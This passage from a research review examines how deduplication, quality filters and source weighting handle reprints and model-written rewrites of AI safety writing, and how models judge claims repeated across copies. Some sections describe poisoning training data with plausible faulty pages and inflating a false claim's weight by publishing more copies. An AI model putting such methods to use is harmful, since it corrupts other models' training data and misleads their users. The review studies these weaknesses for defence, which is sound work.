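| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 8 | 14 | 0.21 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

These rows are not fully comparable because the teams used different shingles, so the same pair of texts could have a similarity of 0.81 in one corpus and 0.7 in another.

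A pair that shares a band is usually only a candidate match. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, the software then estimates the pair's similarity from the full signatures and drops the pair if the estimate is below 0.8, so a pair with a true similarity of 0.81 can share a band and still be dropped. PUFFER treats any pair that shares a band as a match, with no second check.

### What near-copy detection found in news

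The news study by Metales and colleagues is the most useful test of these methods for tracing copies, because it checked what kind of copying produced the matches. The team used five-word shingles from the first 2,000 characters of each article, 64 hash functions and a threshold of 0.6. The software linked 18.9% of the articles into 12,243 clusters, of which 7,550 had two outlets and 165 had between 11 and 50.

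The 18.9% is a lower bound even for near-copies. The sample held only about 28% of the full news corpus, so many articles had copies outside it that the software could not detect. Any estimate of copying from a small sample of a crawl will have the same problem. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one web corpus but 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

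The team classified 150 linked pairs, and the most common kinds were news agency stories (52) and articles shared between titles with the same owner (40). An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the authors then labelled 100 pairs, including unlinked ones, without seeing the drafts, and agreed in every case on whether one text depended on the other.

All 27 false matches came from boilerplate, text that a site repeats on many pages, such as login prompts, paywall notices and report templates. When the team first deleted every line that occurred in at least 20 articles, the share of correct matches rose from 82% to 97%, but seven real copies no longer matched. AI safety pages have plenty of boilerplate too, so an aggregator site's summaries of two different papers, if short, could match mainly because both pages include the site's newsletter form and disclaimer.

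Deleting repeated lines can remove the only evidence of where a text came from, because a standard credit line may appear on hundreds of pages. It is safer to delete such lines from the version used for matching and keep them in the stored document.

Clusters can also include texts that have little in common, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, most software puts all three in one cluster. This was a minor problem in the news data. Among clusters of three or more articles, 5% contained a pair with similarity below the threshold, and no pair was below 0.3.

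#### Reprints and rewrites

To measure what the software missed, Metales and colleagues made their own copies of 200 articles. For the edited reprints, they removed the dateline and agency credit, dropped the first line and cut the last 30%. The software linked 92% of these to the original, and their median similarity was 0.81.

Each rewrite came from a language model asked to retell an article in its own words and keep every fact, name and number. The software linked none of the 200 rewrites to their originals, whether phi4, Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them. The median similarity between rewrite and original was 0.04 for phi4 and 0.06 for the other two. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because texts with no common source can be just as similar.

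#### Ten reprints and one miss

A detection rate of 92% sounds high, but a widely copied claim gives the software many chances to fail. Suppose that ten sites reprint a false report and that the software misses each reprint with probability 0.08, independently of the others. The chance that it links all ten is 0.92^10, or about 0.43. The chance that it misses at least one is:

1 − 0.92^10 = 0.57

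The missed reprint then looks like a second source. A rule that accepts any claim with two separate sources would accept this one more than half the time, and 81% of the time with 20 reprints. Someone who wants to spread a false claim can therefore get it past the rule by publishing more copies.

Assuming that misses are independent may be too pessimistic. The same study generated ten phi4 rewrites of each of 20 articles, and a detector designed for rewrites, described below, missed 6% of them. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the groups would have had at least one missed rewrite, but only 15% did. The misses were concentrated in a few articles that were harder to match than the rest. Twenty groups from one rewriting model are too few to know how general this is.

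### Linking rewrites by names and numbers

A rewrite changes the wording but usually keeps the names, dates and figures. Someone who reports the same event independently tends to add new ones, such as another witness or a different count. Metales and colleagues used this difference in a test they call entity novelty.

The software extracts the distinct names, places, organisations, dates, numbers and quotations from the first 2,500 characters of each text. The novelty of the later text is the share of its items that do not appear in the earlier one. If novelty is below 0.4, the software flags the later text as a copy. The team fixed this threshold before the first run.

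In a made-up example, an article reports that Dana Ruiz of the Northfield Institute tested 12 chatbots in March and that 40% of them failed. It has five items: Dana Ruiz, Northfield Institute, 12, March and 40%. Three later texts could look like this:

| Later text | Items in the text | New items | Novelty | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | Dana Ruiz, Northfield Institute, 12, 40%, Europe | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | Yes |
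| Rewrite with invented details | Dana Ruiz, Northfield Institute, 12, 40%, Lena Voss, Geneva, 2025 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | No |
| Independent report | Northfield Institute, 12, Omar Haddad, Toronto, Tuesday, 31% | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | No |

The score only counts names and numbers in the later text, so leaving out the authors' names does not hide a rewrite. This helps with AI safety copies, which often omit the names but keep the main figures. The software also flags any text without names or numbers, whatever its source, because its novelty score is zero.

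The team tested the method on the rewrites described above and on pairs of real articles about the same event. Two authors labelled the real pairs without seeing the scores, and the results include only the pairs they agreed on.

| Kind of text | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Plain rewrites by phi4 | 91% |
| Plain rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Plain rewrites by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| phi4 rewrites with invented details | 74% |
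| Real articles derived from the same source | 17% (11 of 63) |
| Independent reports of the same event | 1% (1 of 100) |

The 17% is the main weakness. When journalists work from an agency story or press release, they usually add names and figures, which the score counts as new information. It would probably miss a blogger's summary of a safety paper for the same reason if the blogger added a quotation from another researcher. Raising the threshold to 0.5 catches 30% of the journalists' texts but wrongly flags five of the 100 independent reports.

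Because items have to match exactly, the test also counts changed numbers as new information. It would do this for each wrong misalignment rate that the lavx.hu page gives for *Alignment Pretraining*. It may also treat "45%" and "45 percent" as different items, so it makes sense to standardise numbers before running the test on technical writing.

Two texts can get a low score and still disagree. For example, "The institute confirmed the result" and "the institute denied the result" contain the same names. The method also needs a plausible earlier text for comparison, so a search by topic, title or arXiv number has to come first.

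### Comparing meaning with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Embeddings seem well suited to finding rewrites, which change the words but keep most of the meaning.

Independent reports of one event also have similar meanings, which makes them hard to tell apart from rewrites. In tests by Metales and colleagues, the median cosine similarity to the original ranged across embedding models from 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and from 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports. Because these ranges overlap, a threshold that works for one model may fail for another.

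The next table compares how well the methods rank pairs. Each value is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores as more copy-like than a randomly chosen independent report, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. The third row includes two models that compare pairs of texts directly, without embedding each text separately.

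| Method | phi4 rewrites against independent reports | Real derived articles against independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word shingles | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| TF-IDF | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings and similar models | 0.66–0.97 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Names and numbers | 0.98–0.99 | 0.61–0.63 |

TF-IDF and the best embedding model were statistically as good as the novelty test on the model-written rewrites. Shingles worked best on the real derived articles, because journalists often keep whole passages from their source. Researchers who expect both kinds of copy should therefore use at least two methods.

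A good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. Shingles scored 0.92 on rewrites, but when the team chose a threshold that flagged 5% of a broader set of comparison articles, shingles caught only 6% of the rewrites. With thresholds set the same way, embeddings caught between 46% and 75%, and the novelty test caught 91%.

Embeddings also require a lot of computation for large corpora. *SemHash-LLM* (2026), which proposes a mixed system, notes that both the amount of computation and the choice of threshold are hard to control across billions of documents. Smaller projects do use embeddings. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes using MinHash and embeddings together to remove about 80% of the documents from a corpus of web pages about manufacturing, leaving 4.5 million.

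*DecomposeRL* (2026) used a cosine threshold of 0.70 to remove paraphrases from a set of claims for training a fact-checking system. That threshold may suit a team that wants varied training examples, but it looks far too low for weighing evidence, because typical independent reports scored above it with every embedding model in the news study. A developer who used it on full articles could delete most of the independent reporting on an event along with the copies.

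Another idea is to group texts by the language model that wrote them. This would reveal little about where their content came from, and Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, found that accuracy in identifying the model fell from 98.7% to 53.1% after paraphrasing.

### What the remaining copies do to a model

Deduplication is partly meant to stop models from memorising text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested how much altered copies contribute to memorisation. They wrote artificial 100-token passages and added them, along with altered copies, to the training data of four small models. They then checked how easily they could tell from a model's predictions that it had seen a passage, and expressed the effect of each altered copy as a fraction of that of an exact copy.

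A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. The team also had three language models paraphrase the passages and tested the paraphrases on one of the four models. The paraphrases counted for 0.13 to 0.34, depending on which model had written them.

Most of the effect seems to come from shared words. Of the paraphrases, GPT-4o's kept the most original wording and had the strongest effect. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced by random ones, which often ruins the meaning, had a stronger effect (0.43) than any of the paraphrases. By this measure, ten GPT-4o paraphrases would reinforce a passage about as much as three or four exact copies. The rewrites in the news study shared very little wording with their originals, so their effect is probably near the bottom of the range.

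This result is about memorizing a particular passage. It doesn't show whether a model learns a claim better from ten rewrites than from ten reprints, which matters more to someone studying what models learn about alignment debates.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a public training corpus whose makers had already removed documents with a similarity above 0.8. They chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. They scanned 5% of the corpus and scaled up, estimating that each passage had, on average, about 4,000 more near-copies that differed by at most 14 edits. A copy that close counts for at least 0.6 of an exact one. Most text will have far fewer near-copies, because the team chose passages that were already common.

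Passages copied into many different documents survive deduplication because the software compares whole documents. A much-quoted paragraph from a safety essay can appear on a thousand pages that are too different overall to count as near-duplicates. Some developers also delete any sequence of 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere in the corpus. In SlimPajama, that would have left about 2,500 near-copies of each passage that differ from it by no more than 20 edits.

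#### Copy counts as a sign of quality

Removing duplicates also discards information, because the number of copies can indicate which documents people found worth copying. Fang and colleagues tested this with DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus that still contains many duplicates. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138-billion-token samples chosen in different ways, then compared their average scores on 22 tasks and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

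| How the team chose the sample | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove all duplicates, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from the corpus with its duplicates | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Take only documents with at least seven copies, keep one of each | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Rank by the worse of copy count and quality score, keep one of each | 46.1 | 46.0 |

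The first row shows that training on many copies of the same text hurts. Documents with many copies are also more likely to be in the random sample, because each copy is another chance to be picked, but the sample is so small compared with the corpus that it contains few duplicates. The random sample did better than the sample from the deduplicated corpus, which suggests that documents with many copies were better training material on average.

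The effect may shrink for larger models. Models with about 12 billion parameters scored 58.3 on MMLU when trained with the duplicates and 56.8 without them, although that comparison used another team's deduplicated version of the data.

Quality here means performance on benchmarks. The experiment didn't check whether much-copied documents were more accurate, and the "half of AI researchers" claim, for example, spread widely while losing its qualifications. Copy counts are also easy to inflate now that one operator can run more than 200 machine-written sites. The count is still worth storing, since developers may want it when deciding how much weight to give a cluster.

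### Which copy to keep

Once software has grouped the copies, someone has to decide whether to delete the extra ones and which one to keep. Common rules for this make no use of authorship:

- *Wieszcz-XIX* keeps the longest document in each cluster.
- PUFFER, which has processed more than 30 billion documents, keeps the one with the lowest file name and row number within a new batch of data. It removes a document from the batch if it matches anything from earlier batches.
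- *DecomposeRL* keeps the first claim in the list when it removes paraphrases.

For AI safety writing, each rule can delete the original and keep an unattributed reprint. The longest version is often the original, since many reprints cut text, but an aggregator site may make its copy longer by adding an introduction, related links or comments. With PUFFER's rule, the outcome depends on which batch came first. If a developer adds a collection of news sites in January and the Alignment Forum in March, the rule would keep a January reprint without a byline and delete the original post.

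In a cluster of ten near-identical pages, four might lack the author's name. If deduplication keeps one page and the choice is unrelated to authorship, the chance of losing the name is 40%. That loss will affect any later test of what the model knows about the author.

Marking duplicates avoids this. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reports about 51 million clusters of repeated paragraphs in 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library. The researchers kept all of these paragraphs except two clusters of notices about library fines, and added tags with each cluster's identifier. A developer can use the tags to drop the repeats, and a historian can use the same file to study how passages spread from book to book.

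Even there, the main copy in each cluster is the one whose volume barcode comes first alphabetically. This rule makes the result reproducible but doesn't identify the earliest edition. The tags let another team pick a different main copy without processing the books again.

In a corpus for tracing AI safety writing, the main copy should be the earliest version with a verifiable author and date. If the crawl lacks the original, the most complete attributed reprint can take its place, with a link to the original in the reprint's record. The other copies in the group should keep their own addresses and dates, because the shared mistakes that show who copied whom appear only in the copies.

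The corpus should keep different versions of a work by the same authors and label them as versions of one work. The December post and the February revision of *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, may share enough wording to end up in one cluster, but they give different misalignment rates. Keeping only the earliest text would preserve only the 41% and 4% from the December draft, and keeping only the latest would make a faithful copy of that draft look wrong.

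## Filtering and weighting sources in a training corpus

After deduplication, developers filter the remaining documents for quality and decide how much weight to give those that pass. Either step can favour a rewrite over its original. No published study appears to test this on AI safety writing, so the evidence below comes from general web text, news, school newspapers and artificial data.

### How developers train a quality filter

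Many quality filters are classifiers that learn from examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe a common way to build one:

1. The developer chooses a small reference set of text that people consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, books or well-written answers to questions.
2. Software computes an embedding for each document in the reference set and for an equal number of pages from the crawl.
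3. A simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction.

For an ideal classifier, the score of a document x is:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of the document in the reference set and p_crawl(x) is its probability in the crawl. A page that is four times as probable in the reference set as in the crawl scores 0.8. The formula has no term for whether the page is accurate or who wrote it.

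A page can also score well just because it differs from the rest of the crawl. Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering usually improved their models' scores on school science questions, but with several reference sets it made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. They conclude that this kind of "quality" is closely related to similarity in style or subject.

OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 (2020) by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and used it to score opinion pieces from US high school newspapers. On a 100-point scale, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and each doubling of length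 raised it by about 9. If AI safety writing followed the same pattern, a rewrite that turned a researcher's "I think" into impersonal prose would gain about 5 points, but it would lose about 9 if it were half as long as the original.

Newer filters often learn from grades given by a language model. For the French and English models in *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, using criteria that included factual reliability and credible sources. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the grades, but it scored each page from at most its first 512 tokens. In a long paper, those tokens cover little more than the abstract, so errors further down can't affect the score.

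### Rewrites and generated text can score higher

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how a page's style affects the scores classifiers give it for educational value. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each page from 0 to 5.

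After rewriting, the average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a passing score of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the documents passed only after rewriting, depending on the classifier. One classifier also scored a sample sorted into 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in all of them. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting at this scale introduces some errors, so the rise may not be due to style alone.

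The grades used to train the classifiers may be part of the problem. Human raters who applied the same criteria to 100 documents scored them 0.77 points lower, on average, than a language model did. The researchers had picked the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

A filter could drop a conversational forum post on AI safety and keep an encyclopaedic rewrite of it. Deduplication would not prevent this, and the filter's overall statistics would not show the loss. However, many pages score so low that rewriting them would not get them through the filter, and a well-written post may pass as it is.

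Filters can also score faulty text above genuine text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines text from a service that generates plausible but faulty pages to spoil AI training data. Human annotators found at least one defect, such as a made-up fact or broken logic, in about 70% of the text documents they checked. A widely used classifier gave the generated text an average educational score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for genuine web text from a curated corpus. A second classifier scored 43% of the generated text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11% of genuine English pages from a raw crawl. Most of the generated text looked like technical documentation, which may explain the high educational scores.

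Among complete pipelines, which combine classifiers with fixed rules, one kept about half of the generated text and another kept almost none. The pipelines removed generated text because of its format, never because of its errors. One pipeline kept more than half of the genuine technical documentation, while two others kept less than 1%. An alignment paper full of numbers and code could therefore be common in one developer's corpus and missing from another's.

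The closest figure for forum posts is from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), which found that fewer than one in ten ordinary pages with reader comments passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Most web pages fail such filters, so the low rate doesn't show that comments make a page more likely to fail.

### Site lists and cluster weights

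The simplest way to weight sources is to block or favour whole sites. A fairly short list can affect much of a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, the most common 2% of site addresses supply 65% of the documents (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*).

A blocklist works well against an aggregator site that publishes nothing of its own, but less well against copies spread over thousands of small sites, where most of the recent growth in AI-generated text has occurred. Lists also go out of date when sites change hands, as *Space Daily* did. With a single weight for the whole Alignment Forum, a finished paper would count the same as a rough draft.

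Developers can instead count each work once by giving the original full weight and its copies none. If they can't identify the original, they can give each of the n texts in the copy cluster a weight of 1/n. The model still trains on different wordings of the claim, but the cluster counts as one document.

Metales and colleagues tested a version of this rule in a simulation of a model that keeps learning from news. A second model judged each claim after reading only one report from each cluster. This let through fewer false claims that had spread by copying, but it also kept out a few true ones. The rule depends on whether reports are independent, so it doesn't require rating the outlets.

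Some developers instead give more weight to documents that were copied more often. Godey and colleagues started from an English web corpus that deduplication had shrunk by 80%, then repeated the remaining documents in proportion to how often each had been duplicated. This is reasonable if copies are a sign of quality, and experiments on copy counts by Fang and colleagues give the approach some support. However, repeating documents this way also restores the advantage of widely copied false claims.

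### One original, two reprints and ten rewrites

Suppose a corpus contains one original, two reprints and ten rewrites, all the same length. The original is one of 13 documents. Near-copy detection finds the two reprints, and removing them leaves 11 documents. A method for linking rewrites then finds nine of the ten, which is about the rate in the news study's best case. Removing those nine leaves only the original and one rewrite.

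| Treatment | Weight of the original | Weight of the missed rewrite | Total weight | Original's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 13 | 8% |
| Remove the reprints | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Remove the reprints, count the original three times | 3 | 1 | 13 | 23% |
| Also link nine rewrites, keep only the original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Link the same texts, split one weight equally | 1/12 | 1 | 2 | 4% |
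| Link the same texts, give the original half the weight | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 25% |

Removing the reprints barely helps, because most of the copies are rewrites. Linking the rewrites greatly reduces how often the model is trained on the claim. If one independent paper disputes the claim, the ratio of claim to dispute is 13 to 1 before linking and 2 to 1 after.

The missed rewrite gains as much as the original. Its share of the training text about the finding rises from 8% to 50%, so if it has a wrong number, half of that text now has the same wrong number. It is therefore worth checking by hand whatever remains after the software links a cluster, at least for important claims.

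Splitting the weight equally across the cluster limits the claim's total weight just as well, but it cuts the original's share to 4%, half of what it was with no treatment. If most of the rewrites leave out the author, the name will rarely appear in the training data. Giving the original a larger part of the cluster's weight avoids most of this loss.

Real documents differ in length, and models train on tokens. If the original and reprints have 10,000 words each and the rewrites have 500 each, the original supplies 29% of the words before any filtering or weighting. But its main finding may take only a sentence or two, as in each rewrite, so the document count is the better guide for a single claim.

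### Keeping the address and author in the text

Another option leaves the weights alone and gives the model more information. A model that trains only on the text has to guess where it came from. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a sum over possible sources f:

p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

Suppose a model gives a certain next word a probability of 0.6 in an encyclopaedia and 0.1 in a forum post. If the style of the text makes it 80% likely to be from an encyclopaedia and 20% likely to be from a forum post, the word's probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If a label states that the text is a forum post, the probability is 0.1. Without a label, whoever writes the text also controls which source the model infers, and rewriting the text in encyclopaedic style makes the model give an encyclopaedia a higher probability.

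Metadata conditioning labels each training document with information about it, such as its source. Gao and colleagues put each page's site address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, and trained the model to predict only the text. For the last 10%, which they call a cooldown, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. Their method, MeCo, brought a model with 1.6 billion parameters to an average of 56.7 on ten tests. A model trained without the addresses scored 55.7 with the same data and needed 50% more data to reach 56.7.

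The gain doesn't seem to depend on the sites' reputations. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model scored exactly the same, so a label shared by pages from the same site was enough to produce the gain. However, putting an address before a question did affect the finished model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model got 60.9% right with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

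#### When the method fails

Later tests found narrower benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A model trained with web addresses matched an ordinary one after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, but only on tests with five worked examples in the prompt. With no examples, the two models' final average scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers could not reproduce the gain from MeCo, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

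*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found that detailed quality scores worked about as well as addresses, while scores rounded to three levels had no effect. Using both the address and a detailed score gave no lasting benefit over using neither.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained small models, with and without labels, on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, then tested them all without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the strings correctly, while one trained with full labels on half of the strings completed none correctly. Given 25 symbols, both completed a little over 80% correctly. The model trained with labels had relied on them and learned less about recognising a grammar from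 a short extract.

The method may help least with questions about AI safety debates, because these are often short ("Who found that...?"). This is an extrapolation from artificial strings, and a cooldown might reduce the problem.

#### From addresses to reliability and citation

Labels may have more effect on which claims a model treats as true. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on statements that each had one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with other facts in the data, and those with the second contradicted them. When the model was later trained on new statements, it learned more from those with the first tag, although nothing in the new data showed which were true.

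If this carries over to pretraining, a model trained on text with web addresses could learn by itself that certain sites tend to be wrong. But the effect was small, and in one test statements with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain.

Source-aware training teaches a model to cite the documents it was trained on. In the first experiments, described in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 100,000 documents about invented people, each with an identifier added. They then trained it to answer questions and give the identifier of the supporting document. The model could often cite documents that had not appeared in the second stage.

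Each fact was in only one document, so the experiment could not show which of 13 copies a model would cite. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Wikipedia, Common Crawl and arXiv. It still counts a citation as correct if the cited document supports the answer, and a rewrite can do that as well as the original.

None of these experiments used authors' names as labels. A name may be partly recoverable from style, since Fan, Hashemi and colleagues could use a model's internal states to identify which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article. Rewriting the text would probably remove that clue. *MAPLE* (2026) trains otherwise identical models on the same news with and without addresses and countries. Using authors' names instead of countries in this design would directly test whether a model learns who found what.

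Labelling training texts with their sources is practical at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. Developers who may want to add these labels need to store each text's web address, author and date when they extract it, because these details are hard to recover later.

### The case against heavy source weights

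Site reputation is a poor substitute for checking a text. Gururangan and colleagues applied the GPT-3 filter to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 high schools. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not match factuality ratings of news sources. A developer who weights text by such scores favours text that reads like professional journalism, whether or not it is accurate.

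AI safety research is especially exposed to this problem because much of it first appears on forums and small websites, sometimes written by people who have no institution or don't give their full name. Half the names on the *Alignment Pretraining* post are first names or usernames. Heavy site weights would also have favoured the wrong texts about the 2022 survey of AI researchers. The versions in the *New York Times* and *Time* left out important qualifications, while the full results were on AI Impacts' website.

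Weighting every document equally also favors some sources, namely those that publish the most copies. Cluster weights are fairer to unknown authors than site weights because they depend on where a text's content came from. But if software mistakes an independent replication for a copy, the replication loses most or all of its weight. This mistake was rare in the news study, but technical papers that use the same names and figures could be harder to tell apart.

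On this evidence, combining a narrow blocklist of known aggregator sites with moderate cluster weights and stored provenance seems safer than ranking sites by prestige.

### What training-data attribution can add

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular documents contributed to a model's behaviour. A developer could use it to investigate whether the original or the rewrites led a model to give a certain figure. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, that developers should use such estimates to find general properties of useful data and then test those properties on new data. The paper reports no new experiments.

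They also describe limits that matter for copies. A document's source and its shared vocabulary can each raise its attribution score, so a high score for a rewrite might only mean that it uses the same words as the model's answer. Adding up the scores of single documents also doesn't give the effect of the group. In the example above, removing any one of the 13 texts might change almost nothing because the other 12 repeat the claim, but removing all 13 could change the answer completely.

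A high score also doesn't mean changing the document's weight would help. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues (2025) that tried to make a small model less toxic by removing the most influential documents. Removing the top 10% cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers had more success when they worked with individual tokens and corrected for words that toxic and harmless text share.

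Attribution is therefore most useful for choosing what to test. If it points to a cluster of rewrites, a developer can train three small models whose training data differs only in which texts from that cluster it includes: all 13, just the original or just the rewrites. Comparing the figures and names in the models' answers would directly measure the effect of the copies.

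## Judging a claim when a model reads several copies of it

Deduplication and source weights apply to training data. A chatbot that searches the web may still read a paper, two reprints and several rewrites to answer one question, and the pages rarely make clear that they share an origin. No published study appears to test how models handle such copies of AI safety claims. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that use invented people, products and events so that models can't rely on what they learned in training.

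### Source labels and repeated text

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters choose between conflicting statements. Each prompt had two tables about the same fictional person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one of the two values. The team labelled the tables with made-up sources of four kinds: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

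Their measure of preference is how much the labels change the model's answer:

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the value in table A. Suppose it is 0.50 without labels and 0.62 when the labels attribute table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user. The labels then raise the probability of the agency's value by 12 percentage points. The team ran every prompt with the tables in both orders, because many models give a higher probability to one table's value just because of the table's position.

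Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. If the same order applies to AI safety writing, a rewrite on a site with a newspaper-like name has an advantage over a forum post signed "andyk".

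Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for this test. When Schuster and colleagues did so, the model's stated preference was the opposite of its choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Repetition easily overturned the ranking. The team set one government agency against social media users and added support for the users' version in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
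|---|---|
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.04 points |
| Two users, with a separate table each | 33.90 points |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.17 points |

When the social media version of the table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the agency's. Naming a second user added only about 4 to 6 points, so the models responded mostly to the repeated text and hardly at all to how many people posted it.

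The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This helped only a little, and in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

Retraining worked better. The team trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition, and added a prompt about credibility. When a table from a government agency conflicted with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The training had used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source. Nobody has shown that it carries over to ordinary prose, and the researchers note that removing the duplicate tables would have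 worked in a setting this simple.

### How reprints become confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested what happens when every report agrees. They gave a model, called a judge, one or more short news reports of a claim and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each judge accepted. Without a report, almost no judges accepted any of them.

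| Judge | 1 report | 3 reprints | 10 reprints | 3 different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so they could not recognise the false claims and relied on the reports. Two more reprints were enough for the two small judges to accept a doubtful claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a claim after a single report, so the copies had little further effect.

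Being forced to choose between "true" and "false" doesn't explain the effect. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it called 33% of the false claims true after one report and 96% after three reprints.

The fall at ten reprints is harder to explain. Prompt length does not explain it for phi4, which accepted 93% of the claims when three reprints appeared among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers hit the length limit before reaching a verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate at ten reprints from 50% to 61%. Prompt length may explain part of Llama 3.2's fall, because it accepted fewer claims when unrelated reports made the prompt longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such fall.

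The number of outlets also mattered. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. This seems to conflict with the finding by Schuster and colleagues that one user repeating a table was nearly as persuasive as two users. Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, so the difference probably comes from the task. Repetition may be more persuasive when a model chooses between two conflicting tables than when it decides whether a single claim is true.

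Copies had less influence on facts that the judges already knew. With three reprints, phi4 accepted 24% of false statements about known facts, up from 7% with no report. It also accepted more genuine updates to known facts, up from 5% to 20%. By analogy, copies could probably change a model's answer about who wrote a little-known alignment paper more easily than its answer about who wrote a famous one.

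#### Warnings about a shared source

Metales and colleagues tried to correct for the copying by telling the judge in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. With three reprints, the note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% of the false claims with the note, down from 100% without it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 76% to zero. If it had treated the three reprints as one report, the rate should have fallen only to about 64%, its rate for a single report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim itself. When it could answer "unsure", it always did.

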